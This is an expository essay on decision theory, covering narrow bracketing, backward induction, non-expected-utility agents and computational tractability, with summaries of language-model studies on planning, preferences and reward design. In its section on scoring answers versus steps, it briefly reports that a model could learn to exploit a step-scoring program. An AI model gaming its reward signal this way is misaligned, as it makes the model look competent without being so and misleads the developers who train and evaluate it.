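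Santos and colleagues tested their planner on three small examples and three standard problems. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a slippery grid. In Taxi, it drives passengers around, and in MountainCar, it tries to drive an underpowered car up a hill. They compared the planner with two other agents. One acted at random, and the other followed the best plan for the average over infinitely many attempts, a plan that doesn't use earlier steps of the current attempt. Lower scores are better.

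| Task | Random | Best plan for the long-run average | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even coverage, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Even coverage, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Even coverage, MountainCar | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitating another agent, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitating another agent, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitating another agent, MountainCar | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
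| Keeping the worst of three costs low, small example | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

Tree search also did best in the other two small examples, for a total of eight wins and one tie in nine tests. In the standard problems, the planner ran 4,000 simulations at each of 200 steps, or 800,000 in all. FrozenLake allows four moves at each step, which gives about 10^120 possible sequences.

These results are averages over only ten runs, and some of the gains are small. Santos and colleagues don't report the best possible scores, so the planner may still be far from them. The planner is certain to find the best act only as the number of simulations grows without limit. It also needs a simulator, and its table of visits may become too large if there are many states and acts. Still, the experiments show that an agent can do better by planning for its whole trajectory even when it can't find the best plan.

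The agent in these tests scores complete trajectories, and the score doesn't separate across time. But the agent maximises expected utility, so it aims for the highest average score over everything that might happen. Tree search relies on this because it stores an average for each branch. If an agent with rank-dependent utility stored the rank-dependent value of each branch instead, it would make the same mistake as backward induction. So tree search reduces the computation needed when values don't separate across time, but not when they don't separate across chance events.

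### Scoring complete plans

An agent can avoid storing values for branches by drawing complete plans at random and scoring each one. It can then keep the best tenth, draw new plans that resemble them, and repeat. To score a plan with rank-dependent utility, it can simulate the plan a thousand times, sort the payoffs and apply the formula. This procedure does not require the agent's values to separate across items, times or chance events.

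An agent that draws 459 plans at random has a 99% chance of finding one in the top 1%, whether there are a thousand plans or 10^30. But a plan in the top 1% may not be very good. The developer who buys plots at random loses $32.50 on average, and only one of her billion possible purchases makes the full $80.

She does much better if she starts with a random set of plots and changes it one plot at a time. If she started with none, she would buy nothing, because one plot alone loses $7. But once she owns two neighbouring plots, adding another next to them gains at least $3 and selling either of the two never helps, so her improvements lead her towards buying all thirty. About 99.8% of random starting sets contain two neighbouring plots, so one random start is nearly always enough.

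Other problems are harder. If a safe opens only for one six-digit code, the scores of wrong codes don't help the agent choose which code to try next, so it has to try half a million on average. Unlike an agent that uses bounds, an agent that samples plans also can't tell how much it might gain by searching longer.

Chance makes complete plans much longer, so over many stages the agent can sample only plans that it can state briefly, such as "stop when the total reaches $1,000". It must also be able to score them. The bettor at Ellsberg's urn judges a plan by the worst probabilities consistent with what they know, and scoring even one plan this way can be NP-hard. Sampling more plans only adds more of these problems to solve.

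## What people and current AI systems do

People often decide one thing at a time even when there are only a few combinations to compare. Psychologists and economists call this narrow bracketing, and they call looking for the best combination broad bracketing.

### Two choices on one page

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised the classic experiment in 1981, and Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated it with real money. Participants saw two decisions on the same sheet and knew that both would count:

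- a sure gain of £2.40 (A), or a 25% chance of gaining £10 (B);
- a sure loss of £7.50 (C), or a 75% chance of losing £10 (D).

Many people prefer certainty when they stand to gain and a gamble when they stand to lose. Someone with these preferences will pick A and D, and adding up the payments shows that this is a mistake.

| Combination | With probability 25% | With probability 75% |
|---|---|---|
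| A and D | gain £2.40 | lose £7.60 |
| B and C | gain £2.50 | lose £7.50 |

Choosing B and C gives the same gamble as choosing A and D, with 10p added, but 28% of the 53 participants chose A and D. Rabin and Weizsäcker gave another 45 people the four combinations with the amounts already added up, and none of them chose A and D.

They also surveyed the general American population, using larger but hypothetical amounts. This table shows how many people chose a dominated combination, which is one that is worse than some other combination regardless of a person's attitude to risk.

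| Problem | Two separate decisions | One choice between combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem, laboratory | 28% | 0% |
| Original problem, survey | 66% | 6% |
| New problem with a possible loss in each decision | 50% | 29% |
| New problem with less regular amounts | 40% | 3% |

The 29% in the third row can't be due to bracketing, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for it. They also fitted a statistical model in which everyone has the same tastes but some people bracket narrowly and others broadly, and estimated that about 89% of people bracket narrowly.

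The danger can arise even when an agent treats gains and losses alike. Suppose the logarithmic agent from the repeated gambles judges each payment as though it had no other money. It first takes $100 for certain over a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing. It then takes a coin toss for $1,000 or $2,000 over $1,400 for certain. These choices leave it with $1,100 or $2,100. The opposite choices would have left it with $1,400 or $2,400, with the same probabilities.

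The agent loses $300 because it gives up $400 of expected money to avoid the first toss but won't give up $100 to avoid the second. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that some such pair of choices exists for any narrow bracketer whose aversion to a gamble changes when the same sum is added to every payoff. The exponential agent is safe because it values the second toss at exactly $1,000 more than the first. An agent that maximises expected money is also safe. These agents' goals are the only two that, according to Marthe and colleagues, an agent can pursue perfectly without remembering what it has earned.

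All this assumes the gambles are independent. If they are correlated, only an agent that maximises expected money is sure to avoid dominated choices. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that this is the Dutch book theorem in another form. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends their result to people who combine some sources of income and keep others apart. Except in the exponential case, any such grouping can lead to dominated choices, though coarser groups make them easier to avoid.

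This is awkward for step 5 of the argument from cost, in which losses push an agent towards expected utility. The logarithmic agent already maximises expected utility within each choice. It loses $300 because it chooses separately, and to avoid that it has to combine its choices or change its utility function to one of two special kinds. (Modibo Camara's theorem, which comes up in the next section, links limited computation to bracketing.)

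### Whether effort explains bracketing

Adding up the options for participants had an effect, which suggests that the effort of doing the arithmetic matters. But people may also fail to notice that there is anything to add. Several other findings help separate these explanations, and most count against effort.

People who answered three maths questions correctly chose dominated combinations only slightly less often than others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Rabin and Weizsäcker infer that numerical complexity doesn't determine whether people consider their choices together.

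Putting the two decisions on separate screens with other tasks between them, which made them harder to consider together, had no consistent effect either. The rate of dominated choices fell from 53% to 44% in one problem and rose from 36% to 43% in another. Multiplying hypothetical stakes by a hundred raised the rate in the laboratory from 34% to 54%, although a person who weighs effort against money should think harder as the stakes rise. This is weak evidence, because nobody stood to gain or lose the larger sums.

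Another possible explanation is that people dislike complicated options. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) points out that the two combinations in the original problem are about equally complicated, so that dislike alone can't explain why people choose the worse one.

Most people in the experiments of *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) were close to fully narrow or fully broad bracketers. The paper takes this as a sign that narrow bracketing is a rule of thumb rather than a preference. Narrow bracketers may not know how to combine choices, may not realise how much they could gain by doing so, or may want to simplify the decision.

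So the effort of adding four pairs of numbers is probably not why people choose A and D. Effort could still explain where the habit of deciding separately came from. A person makes too many risky choices over a lifetime to combine them all, so deciding separately may be a sensible general policy that people then apply even to a sheet with two questions. The experiments can't test this because they begin with adults who already have the habit.

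These results suggest that bracketing doesn't change what people want. People who saw the complete combinations mostly avoided the dominated one, so their preferences between whole outcomes seem sound. People who bracket go wrong in working out which outcome they are choosing. That supports the claim that limited agents decide part by part, but not the stronger claim in step 3 that they come to *value* the parts separately.

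### How people divide a route

In navigation, researchers can calculate how much planning a subgoal saves. Someone walking from work to an unfamiliar post office might head first for a café she knows, because the rest of the route is easy to plan from there. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals in this way, balancing the length of the route against the work of finding it. They value each stretch of a route as

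value = −(expected number of steps) − (expected search time)

and add up the stretches. The best subgoals are those that give the highest average value over all the journeys a person might have to make.

Aiming for a subgoal, such as a halfway point, speeds up a systematic search but hinders someone who wanders at random, because they might otherwise have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

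To test the theory, Correa and colleagues had 806 people learn their way around networks of eight places. They drew 30 networks at random from the 11,117 possible, because earlier studies had relied on networks with an obvious bottleneck, where nearly every theory predicts the same subgoal. After 30 practice journeys, participants said which place they would use as a subgoal on various trips. The table shows how much better each account predicted their answers than random guessing, measured by a likelihood-ratio statistic.

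| Account of how people choose subgoals | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|
| Choose places that lie on many shortest routes | 5,598 |
| Reduce the cost of a search that gradually looks further ahead | 5,183 |
| Reduce the cost of a search that explores outward evenly | 4,413 |
| Find the shortest description of the best routes | 3,930 |
| Find clusters of connected places | 3,679 |
| Reduce the cost of wandering at random | 687 |

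Among the accounts of what subgoals are for, the one based on reducing search did best, but the simple rule in the top row did better still. The rule usually picks the same places as that account, and Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a shortcut, so that they don't have to work out how much computation planning would take before they plan.

This is better evidence than the bracketing experiments that people divide tasks to save computation, because the rival theories made different predictions and did worse. But everyone had the same goal, to reach a place in as few steps as possible, and the length of a route is just the sum of the steps in its parts. The study therefore doesn't test what people do when dividing a task would mean ignoring something they care about.

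### Scores for answers and scores for steps

Developers training a language model to solve problems face a similar choice between scoring its complete answer and scoring each step.

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one program to judge solutions to maths problems by their final answers and another to judge every step. Each program then picked the most promising of many complete solutions to each problem. The program trained on steps picked a correct one for about 78% of problems, and the other for about 72%. The program trained on steps ranked whole solutions by multiplying together its estimates that each step was correct, so it calculated the value of a whole solution from the values of its parts.

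DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, showed that a model can learn a lot from scores for whole answers. Its developers trained it on maths and programming problems mainly by checking whether the final result was right. They reported that steps were hard to define and check, that a model could learn to exploit the program scoring them, and that the benefit didn't justify the extra computation. In this case, limiting computation was a reason to score the whole answer rather than its parts, because a final answer took less work to check than the reasoning behind it.

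DeepSeek's method turns a single score for a whole answer into credit for its parts. It generates several answers to the same question and compares their scores. Suppose one answer out of four is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. The method divides these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.43, which gives 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the others. It then assigns each answer's result to every piece of text in that answer.

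A useless remark in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the decisive step. But over many questions, the steps that tend to appear in correct answers are reinforced the most.

Other methods train a second network to predict the final score from an unfinished answer, and credit each step with the change in the prediction. For example, a program might earn 10 for collecting a complete pair of shoes. The second network predicts 2 at the start, 5 once the program has a left shoe, and 10 once it has both. The credits, 3 and 5, add up to the final score minus the first prediction. The reward still isn't separable, because a second left shoe instead of the right one would have earned nothing.

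A grader who scores each step of a solution separately may still read the whole solution first and mark a step down because it doesn't fit the rest. So we can't tell from the form of the training score whether the trained system's preferences are separable. We also can't tell how the system computes, because a model trained only on scores for whole answers may learn to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going.

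### Language models on long planning problems

Until recently, language models failed at all but the smallest planning problems. A common test used at most five blocks to stack and had solutions of up to 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps, along with seven other kinds of task. They generated 360 new problems and checked every plan with a program. They also replaced meaningful names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

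| Planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the models' valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729. Difficulty depended on the kind of problem as well as the length of the plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems of one kind, which mostly requires repeating the same pattern of actions, but only 15 of the 45 Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. The best conventional planner solved 22 of the Sokoban puzzles.

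The models also used far more computation. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that when it had to rearrange blocks, it often moved all of them to the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This helped keep long problems manageable because it separated taking the old towers apart from building the new ones. No block moves more than twice, so the plan's length grows only in proportion to the number of blocks.

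Dismantling every tower and then rebuilding takes less thought, but it can require many extra moves. If a tower of ten blocks is correct except that the top block belongs on the table, one move is enough. This strategy takes 17 moves, nine to dismantle the tower and eight to rebuild it without the top block.

These problems don't test which plans a model prefers, because Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, regardless of length. They note that conventional planners keep a clear advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. The results show that a language model can produce and keep track of a long plan, which an agent would have to do before it could compare whole plans, but not that it can compare them.

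### Whether language models add up values

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put sixteen questions from psychology to twelve language models, most released between 2022 and 2024. One question, from Tversky and Kahneman, tests narrow framing. In the original study, many people said they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but not on a $125 one.

Six of the sixteen questions were about preferences. The four most capable models answered at least three of these mostly as people do, contrary to expected utility, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on five. Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers than smaller and older ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models departed from expected utility because they lacked computing power. Bini and colleagues suspect that the larger models picked up human preferences through training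 on human feedback.

This is limited evidence about bracketing because the other five questions concern matters such as loss aversion and impatience. The prompts also told the models to treat the scenarios as completely separate, so the study doesn't test whether a model would combine them without that instruction. A more direct test would be to give a model Rabin and Weizsäcker's two decisions, first separately and then as four combinations.

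*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) comes closer, because it varies whether a model sees outcomes alone or together. Models rated how results of 50:50 gambles would feel, from −50 to 50. When they rated each result in isolation, every model's ratings followed a curve like that of human ratings, with each extra amount adding less than the one before. The curve straightened when models saw their earlier ratings or rated all the results in one prompt.

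This matters because bracketing is harmful in problems like Rabin and Weizsäcker's only when the agent's values are curved. An agent that values payments linearly can judge each one alone and add up the results without ever choosing a dominated combination. So a model's bracketing might look risky or safe depending on how the experimenter laid out the prompt. The models' ratings were also a poor guide to their choices, since predictions based on the ratings were not reliably better than those from ordinary utility-based models of choice.

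The most direct evidence on bundles comes from moral judgement. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading models which of two people was morally better. In some comparisons, each person had done one thing, such as returning a lost wallet. In others, each had done two. They used 29,134 choices to rate the single acts and the pairs with the Elo system, which ranks chess players by their wins and losses.

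The sum of the models' ratings for two separate acts explained 73% of the variation in their ratings of pairs, so addition is a good first approximation. The summed ratings were almost equal for people with one heroic act and one minor wrong (2,119) and people with two small kindnesses (2,120). But all ten models ranked the first group higher, by 35 points on average, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. On five comparisons of this kind, 25 human participants agreed with the models in 62% of their choices, which is compatible with an even split.

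The extra weight on heroic acts is compatible with the models having separable moral preferences. Suppose a judge gives 3 points for a heroic act, 1 for a small kindness and −0.5 for a minor wrong, and always adds. Someone with a heroic act and a minor wrong gets 2.5, while someone with two small kindnesses gets 2. Ratings from single-act contests could understate the heroic act's value, because once an act wins nearly every contest, making it more heroic hardly raises its rating. The extra weight persisted when Zhang and colleagues left out acts that had won or lost every contest, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. An experimenter could test separability by keeping one act the same in both pairs and checking whether changing that shared act ever reverses the ranking.

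The choices also concern other people's conduct, not goods or plans that a model might want for itself. And there may be no single set of values to find. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studied seven models as they compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. Their choices sometimes formed cycles, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, like the professor's ranking of her contracts. No single utility function, even with random errors added, could account for these cycles, and a mixture of several rankings predicted new choices better. Averaging a model's choices into one scale, as a rating system does, could therefore hide conflicts between rankings that the model follows at different times.

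Language models can at least work with someone else's non-additive values. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), a model compares bundles of university courses on a student's behalf, where some courses are worth more together and others partly replace one another. The model lists the courses the student likes in each bundle, then looks for courses that complement one another or overlap before choosing. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, writing out this reasoning raised the share of correct comparisons from 59% to over 70%. The extra text takes more computation, but the model doesn't have to list every possible bundle or treat the courses as separate.

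## Whether cheap evaluation makes an agent an expected-utility maximiser

Step 5 of the argument from computational cost still needs a test. If an agent comes to value the parts of a plan separately because it lacks the computing power to do anything else, does that make it an expected-utility maximiser, or push it towards becoming one?

Maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for plans to be easy to evaluate. Mutti and colleagues' exploring agent, which aims to cover every place evenly within one attempt, can maximise expected utility over complete histories and still face an NP-hard problem. Other agents don't maximise expected utility but can work backward from stored values as easily as any agent that does.

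### Stepwise values that are not expected utilities

The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed the best-known example in 1978. Their agent has recursive utility, which means that it values each point in a decision tree by combining today's payment with the stored values of the points that may come next. A simple rule of this kind is

value now = payment now + (average of √(value at the next step))²

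Suppose the agent will receive $900 next year, and $1,600 the year after if a fair coin lands heads. If the toss happens just before the second payment, next year's position is worth 900 + (½ × 40)² = 1,300, and today's position is worth the same. If the toss happens before the first payment, next year's position is worth either 2,500 or 900, and today's is worth (½ × 50 + ½ × 30)² = 1,600. The agent would therefore pay up to $300 today for the earlier toss, even if it can't act on the result.

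No expected-utility maximiser that cares only about payments would do this, since both arrangements give the same payments with the same probabilities. In Dubois and colleagues' terms, the agent gives up tree reduction. It still averages over any single toss, using square roots, so its choices among risks that resolve at the same moment obey expected utility. In 1989, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin extended the approach to agents that violate expected utility even for those risks.

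An agent that pays $200 for the early toss ends up $200 poorer than if it had waited, whichever way the coin lands. If only payments matter, that money is wasted. But the agent may also value knowing the result sooner, as someone waiting for a medical result might.

Worst-case expected utility is another example, and it doesn't depend on wanting to know things early. In the coin-and-urn game, backward induction failed because it evaluated heads using an urn with no black balls and tails using an urn with no yellow balls, though there was only one urn. Suppose instead that the agent believes there may be a different urn for each side of the coin. It specifies a separate set of probabilities at each chance event, and any combination of them is possible. Economists call such a set of probabilities rectangular. The worst case for a whole plan then consists of the worst case at each point, so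 the agent can work backward one point at a time.

This agent still has the preferences that many people show at Ellsberg's urn, so it isn't an expected-utility maximiser. If there really are two urns, it can evaluate plans with little computation and without a false belief. If there is only one, the saving in computation depends on a false belief, and the agent will see no advantage in betting on black after heads and yellow after tails, even though that plan wins a third of the time whatever the urn contains.

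*Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) gives a similar condition for a rule that averages over the possible probability distributions instead of assuming the worst one.

### Whether the order of chance events matters

In the 1980s, LaValle and Wapman claimed in *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!* that solving a decision tree backward requires accepting the independence axiom, the separability condition central to expected utility. A reply, *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?*, argued that working backward is usually legitimate without the axiom, but that it is a mistake to turn the tree into a table of complete plans and expect the same answer.

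Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, identify the extra assumption that leads to independence. Their example is an ice-cream vendor whose profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst can draw the tree with the weather first or with the crowd first. If the agent works backward with the weather first, it has to value the two warm outcomes as a group, without looking at the cold ones. With the crowd first, it has to value the two big-crowd outcomes as a group. If both trees must always produce the same ranking, the agent's preferences have to be separable in both ways at once. A theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1968 then implies that every single outcome is separable from the rest, so the value of the whole is a sum with one term for each:

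value = φ₁(warm, big) + φ₂(warm, small) + φ₃(cold, big) + φ₄(cold, small)

This is nearly expected utility, except that a dollar may still be worth more in warm weather than in cold. Sarin and Wakker regard this difference as small, and it disappears if the agent knows the probabilities and accepts reordering for all events.

Having only one order to respect constrains the agent very little. It can use one rule for the warm outcomes, another for the cold ones and a third to combine the two results, provided all three rules are continuous and always rank a higher profit as better.

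The urn shows how much the order of the coin flip and the draw can matter. Suppose an agent plans to bet $100 on black after heads and on yellow after tails, and computes the worst case at each point in turn. If the coin comes first, the worst case after either result is that the bet can't win, so the plan is worth nothing. If the draw comes first, the plan loses on a red ball and has a 50% chance of winning on any other. Two-thirds of the balls aren't red, so the plan is worth $33.33.

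Sarin and Wakker find it "eminently reasonable" in decision analysis that the order of two consecutive chance events shouldn't matter, because the analyst chooses it arbitrarily. It is hard to disagree when both results arrive together. But this argument is about rationality and has little to do with computational cost. An agent that always works backward from the last event to the first does no more computation than one whose valuations wouldn't change if the events were reordered.

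Some rules also give a different value when applied in steps. For example, an agent with rank-dependent utility, where φ(p) = p² and utility equals dollars, might face four equally likely payoffs of $0, $240, $320 and $480. By the formula, the lottery is worth 9/16 × 240 + 1/4 × 80 + 1/16 × 160 = $165. If the agent first learns whether its payoff is one of the lower two or the upper two, and applies the same φ to the updated chances, the lower pair is worth $60 and the upper pair $360. Combining these gives 60 + 1/4 × 300 = $135.

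The agent can recover the $165 by valuing the lower pair at $100 instead of $60, but it then has to weigh those payoffs as though it would have received the best possible result had the news been good. Stomper and Vierø (2015), in *Iterated Expectations under Rank-Dependent Expected Utility and Model Consistency*, prove that this kind of repair works only if every payoff in one group is at least as good as every payoff in the other, and only if the agent's assumption about what it missed matches that split. The repair therefore fails if the news separates $0 and $320 from $240 and $480. Stomper and Vierø consider the conditions so restrictive that they amount to an impossibility result.

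An agent that adopted the stepwise calculation as its actual goal would need little computation, but it wouldn't be an expected-utility maximiser. It would value the lottery at $165 if it learned everything at once and at $135 if it learned in stages, so it would pay up to $30 to avoid the first piece of news.

### Losing a dollar whatever happens

Problems arise when an agent judges its plans by one standard at the outset and its later choices by another. Jean-Yves Jaffray gives a clear example in *Implementing resolute choice under uncertainty*. His agent uses Choquet expected utility, which has the same form as rank-dependent utility except that the agent assigns a weight directly to each event. The weight of a combined event needn't equal the sum of the weights of its parts. In Ellsberg's urn example, red can have a weight of 1/3, black and yellow 0 each, and "black or yellow" 2/3.

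The agent first chooses between "down", which leaves it nothing more to decide, and "up". If it goes up, someone tosses a coin. After heads, the agent bets on red or black, and after tails, on red or yellow. Each bet pays $100 if it wins, and a bet on black or yellow also pays $2 whether it wins or loses. The table leaves out the two plans that bet on red only once, which score lower. (Jaffray writes the small sums as ε and 2ε, and any small enough amount will do.)

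| Plan | What it pays | Value at the outset |
|---|---|---|
| Down | $1, plus $100 for black after heads or yellow after tails | $34.33 |
| Up, then red both times | $100 for red | $33.33 |
| Up, then black after heads and yellow after tails | $2, plus $100 for black after heads or yellow after tails | $35.33 |

The last plan pays $1 more than "down" in every case. But a sophisticated agent predicts that after either result of the toss it will prefer red, at $33.33, to the alternative, at $2. So it treats the last plan as unavailable, compares "down" with "up, then red both times", and chooses "down".

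In Fargier and colleagues' version of this game, backward induction led to a plan that scored worse when evaluated at the outset. Here the agent ends up a dollar worse off than it could have been, whatever the results of the coin toss and the urn draw. This is good evidence for step 4, the claim that an agent that values parts separately while violating expected utility theory will sometimes pay money and get nothing in return.

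However, the agent with a separate urn for each side of the coin doesn't make this mistake. It thinks both urns may be unfavourable, so it values "down" at $1, goes up and bets on red both times. No other plan beats that one in every case. This agent violates expected utility theory just as Jaffray's does, but it values "down" by the same standard it will use after the toss. The lost dollar therefore comes from a mismatch between the standards used before and after the toss. Becoming an expected-utility maximiser would remove that mismatch, but so would adopting separate probability sets, at least for trees that reveal events in the order for which the agent specified those sets.

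### Choosing among undominated plans

Jaffray proposes a third way, which leaves the agent's criterion alone. Call a plan dominated if another available plan pays at least as much in every case and more in some. The agent can avoid dominated plans without comparing every pair:

1. It picks several sets of positive weights for the possible cases (here, the six combinations of coin and colour), as though they were probabilities.
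2. For each set, it uses dynamic programming to find the plan with the highest weighted average payoff. Nothing dominates this plan, since a dominating plan would have a higher average.
3. It deletes every branch of the tree that none of these plans uses.
4. It works backward through what is left, this time using its real criterion.

Jaffray calls this justifiable choice. It protects the agent from money pumps. Any plan in which the agent pays a fee to return to an earlier position is dominated, because refusing leaves the agent with the same opportunities plus the fee. Step 3 therefore removes that branch. For a similar reason, the agent never pays to avoid information.

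In the urn game, step 3 removes "down", so the agent bets on red both times. That plan isn't dominated, but at the start the agent scores it at $33.33, which is lower than its score for the plan it ruled out.

Justifiable choice doesn't rule out every dominated plan, because the agent can combine parts of different plans. If "down" in the urn game instead pays $1 plus $100 for red, betting on red both times is dominated. But red after heads is still part of an undominated plan (with yellow after tails), and red after tails is part of another (with black after heads), so step 3 eliminates neither branch. An agent that looks ahead would go down here and avoid the dominated plan. Jaffray constructs a more complicated tree, with eight possible cases, in which even an agent that looks ahead assembles a dominated plan.

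His stronger procedure changes step 4. At each later choice, the agent marks its favourite continuation. One step earlier, it considers only continuations that belong to one of the plans from step 2 and contain at least one marked favourite. It picks the best of these by its real criterion. It never joins a piece of one plan to a piece of another, so it always finishes with a plan that nothing dominates.

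Each set of weights requires one pass through the tree, which takes 341 comparisons in the five-stage problem. Twenty sets take 6,820 comparisons, while listing the plans would mean valuing more than two billion of them.

The agent may have to act against its later preferences to finish the plan. Jaffray thinks it unrealistic to expect people to sacrifice an unlimited amount for an undominated plan, so he also describes a version in which each later self is willing to give up no more than a fixed amount. That version can fail to find a plan. After heads in the original urn game, for instance, the agent would have to give up $31.33 of value to bet on black. A designer who can make an agent keep to its plan doesn't have this problem.

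The procedure can also miss the plan that looks best at the outset. In the urn game, both later selves favour red, so every plan the agent considers bets on red at least once, and it settles for $33.33. A resolute agent could instead score all the plans from step 2 before play begins and follow the best one. If it gives each colour a weight of one-third in step 1, those plans will include the one worth $35.33.

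Even then, step 2 can miss the plan a cautious agent likes best, so finding the best plan is much harder than avoiding sure losses. Suppose one plan pays 10 in the first of two cases and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third pays 4 in both. Neither of the others dominates the third plan, and an agent that judges plans by their worst case likes it best. But whatever the weights, one of the first two has a weighted average of at least 5, while the third averages 4, so step 2 never finds it.

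### What limited computation does to an expected-utility maximiser

Modibo Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, assumes expected utility and asks what limited computation adds to it. He studies an agent that makes many decisions at once. For each decision it picks one lottery from a short list, and its choice from one list doesn't limit its choices from the others. Thirty decisions with two options each take only sixty lotteries to describe, but allow more than a billion combinations.

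Camara calls an agent's choices rational if they always maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function. The choices are tractable if an algorithm can make them in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length. They are symmetric if it doesn't matter which decision a payoff comes from, as with income from different investments.

The first theorem states that if P ≠ NP (if, that is, no fast method exists for NP-hard problems), choices that are rational, tractable and symmetric must come from a utility function that adds up:

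u(x₁, x₂, …) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + …

Such an agent can make each decision separately, so it behaves exactly like a narrow bracketer. If it cares only about its total income, it must also be risk-neutral.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a shopping problem. Suppose a shopper can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so that her utility is the largest of her payoffs, not their sum. Take a puzzle with three clauses, and let each be the one that counts with probability 1/3. For each variable, she chooses between a "true" lottery and a "false" lottery, which pay 1 when the clause that counts is one that her choice satisfies:

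| Choice | v₁ or v₂ | not v₁ or v₃ | not v₂ or not v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₁ false | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₂ true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ false | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v₃ true | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₃ false | 0 | 0 | 1 |

She gets a utility of 1 when at least one of her lotteries pays, so her expected utility is the fraction of clauses she satisfies. Making v₁ and v₃ true and v₂ false satisfies all three. For longer puzzles, finding the most clauses an assignment can satisfy is NP-hard even with two variables per clause, so maximising her expected utility is also NP-hard.

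Other utility functions need a more complicated construction. If utility is the square of total income, a clause with two true parts would count for 4 and a clause with one would count for 1. Camara splits each clause's share of the probability into three equal parts and adjusts the payoffs so that every satisfied clause contributes 14/9 and every unsatisfied one 6/9. A similar construction exists for every symmetric utility function that isn't additively separable.

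The logarithmic agent could plan with a running total because it saw each payoff before making its next choice and its gambles were independent. Camara's agent chooses everything in advance, and its lotteries depend on shared events, so it would need a separate running total for each event. The number of possible combinations of totals soon becomes enormous. The theorem requires good choices from every such menu, including menus built to encode puzzles.

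Without symmetry, some interactions between decisions are tractable. Someone deciding where to live, and whether to buy snow boots and a swimsuit, can work out the best purchases for each city and then choose the city. Camara calls this kind of method dynamic choice bracketing. The amount of interaction in a utility function can be measured using a graph with a point for each decision and a line between any two that interact. The graph's Hadwiger number is the largest number of points that can remain after deleting points and merging neighbouring ones until every remaining point has a line to every other. The second theorem, which relies on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that if an agent is rational and tractable, the Hadwiger number of its utility function's graph can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

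Camara also states the converse, that a utility function within this limit is always tractable, but this seems too strong. A square grid of the developer's plots has a Hadwiger number of at most 4, however large the grid, as does any graph that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Yet Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that a physics problem of the same form, finding the lowest-energy state of a flat grid of magnets in a magnetic field, is NP-hard. The argument from computational limits depends only on the original claim, that tractability restricts interaction, so this doubt doesn't affect it.

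### When breaking the axioms does better

The last of Camara's theorems creates a difficulty for step 5. Suppose the agent wants to maximise the expected square root of its total income. If no fast algorithm can solve 3-SAT, even with a limited amount of help prepared in advance for each problem size, the agent can't always do this exactly in a reasonable time. It could satisfy the axioms by choosing as though it had a simpler utility function, but then it can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result as the number of decisions grows.

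Suppose there are 100 equally likely states and 98 decisions, and an agent values its total winnings at their square root. Each decision is between a shared ticket, which pays $1 in states 99 and 100, and an individual ticket, which pays $1 in just one of the first 98 states, a different one for each decision. An agent that decides separately always picks the shared ticket, because it is twice as likely to pay. This gives it a 2% chance of $98, for a value of 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20. Always picking the individual ticket gives a 98% chance of $1, for a value of 0.98. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 states, deciding separately achieves only about 2% of the value of always picking the individual ticket.

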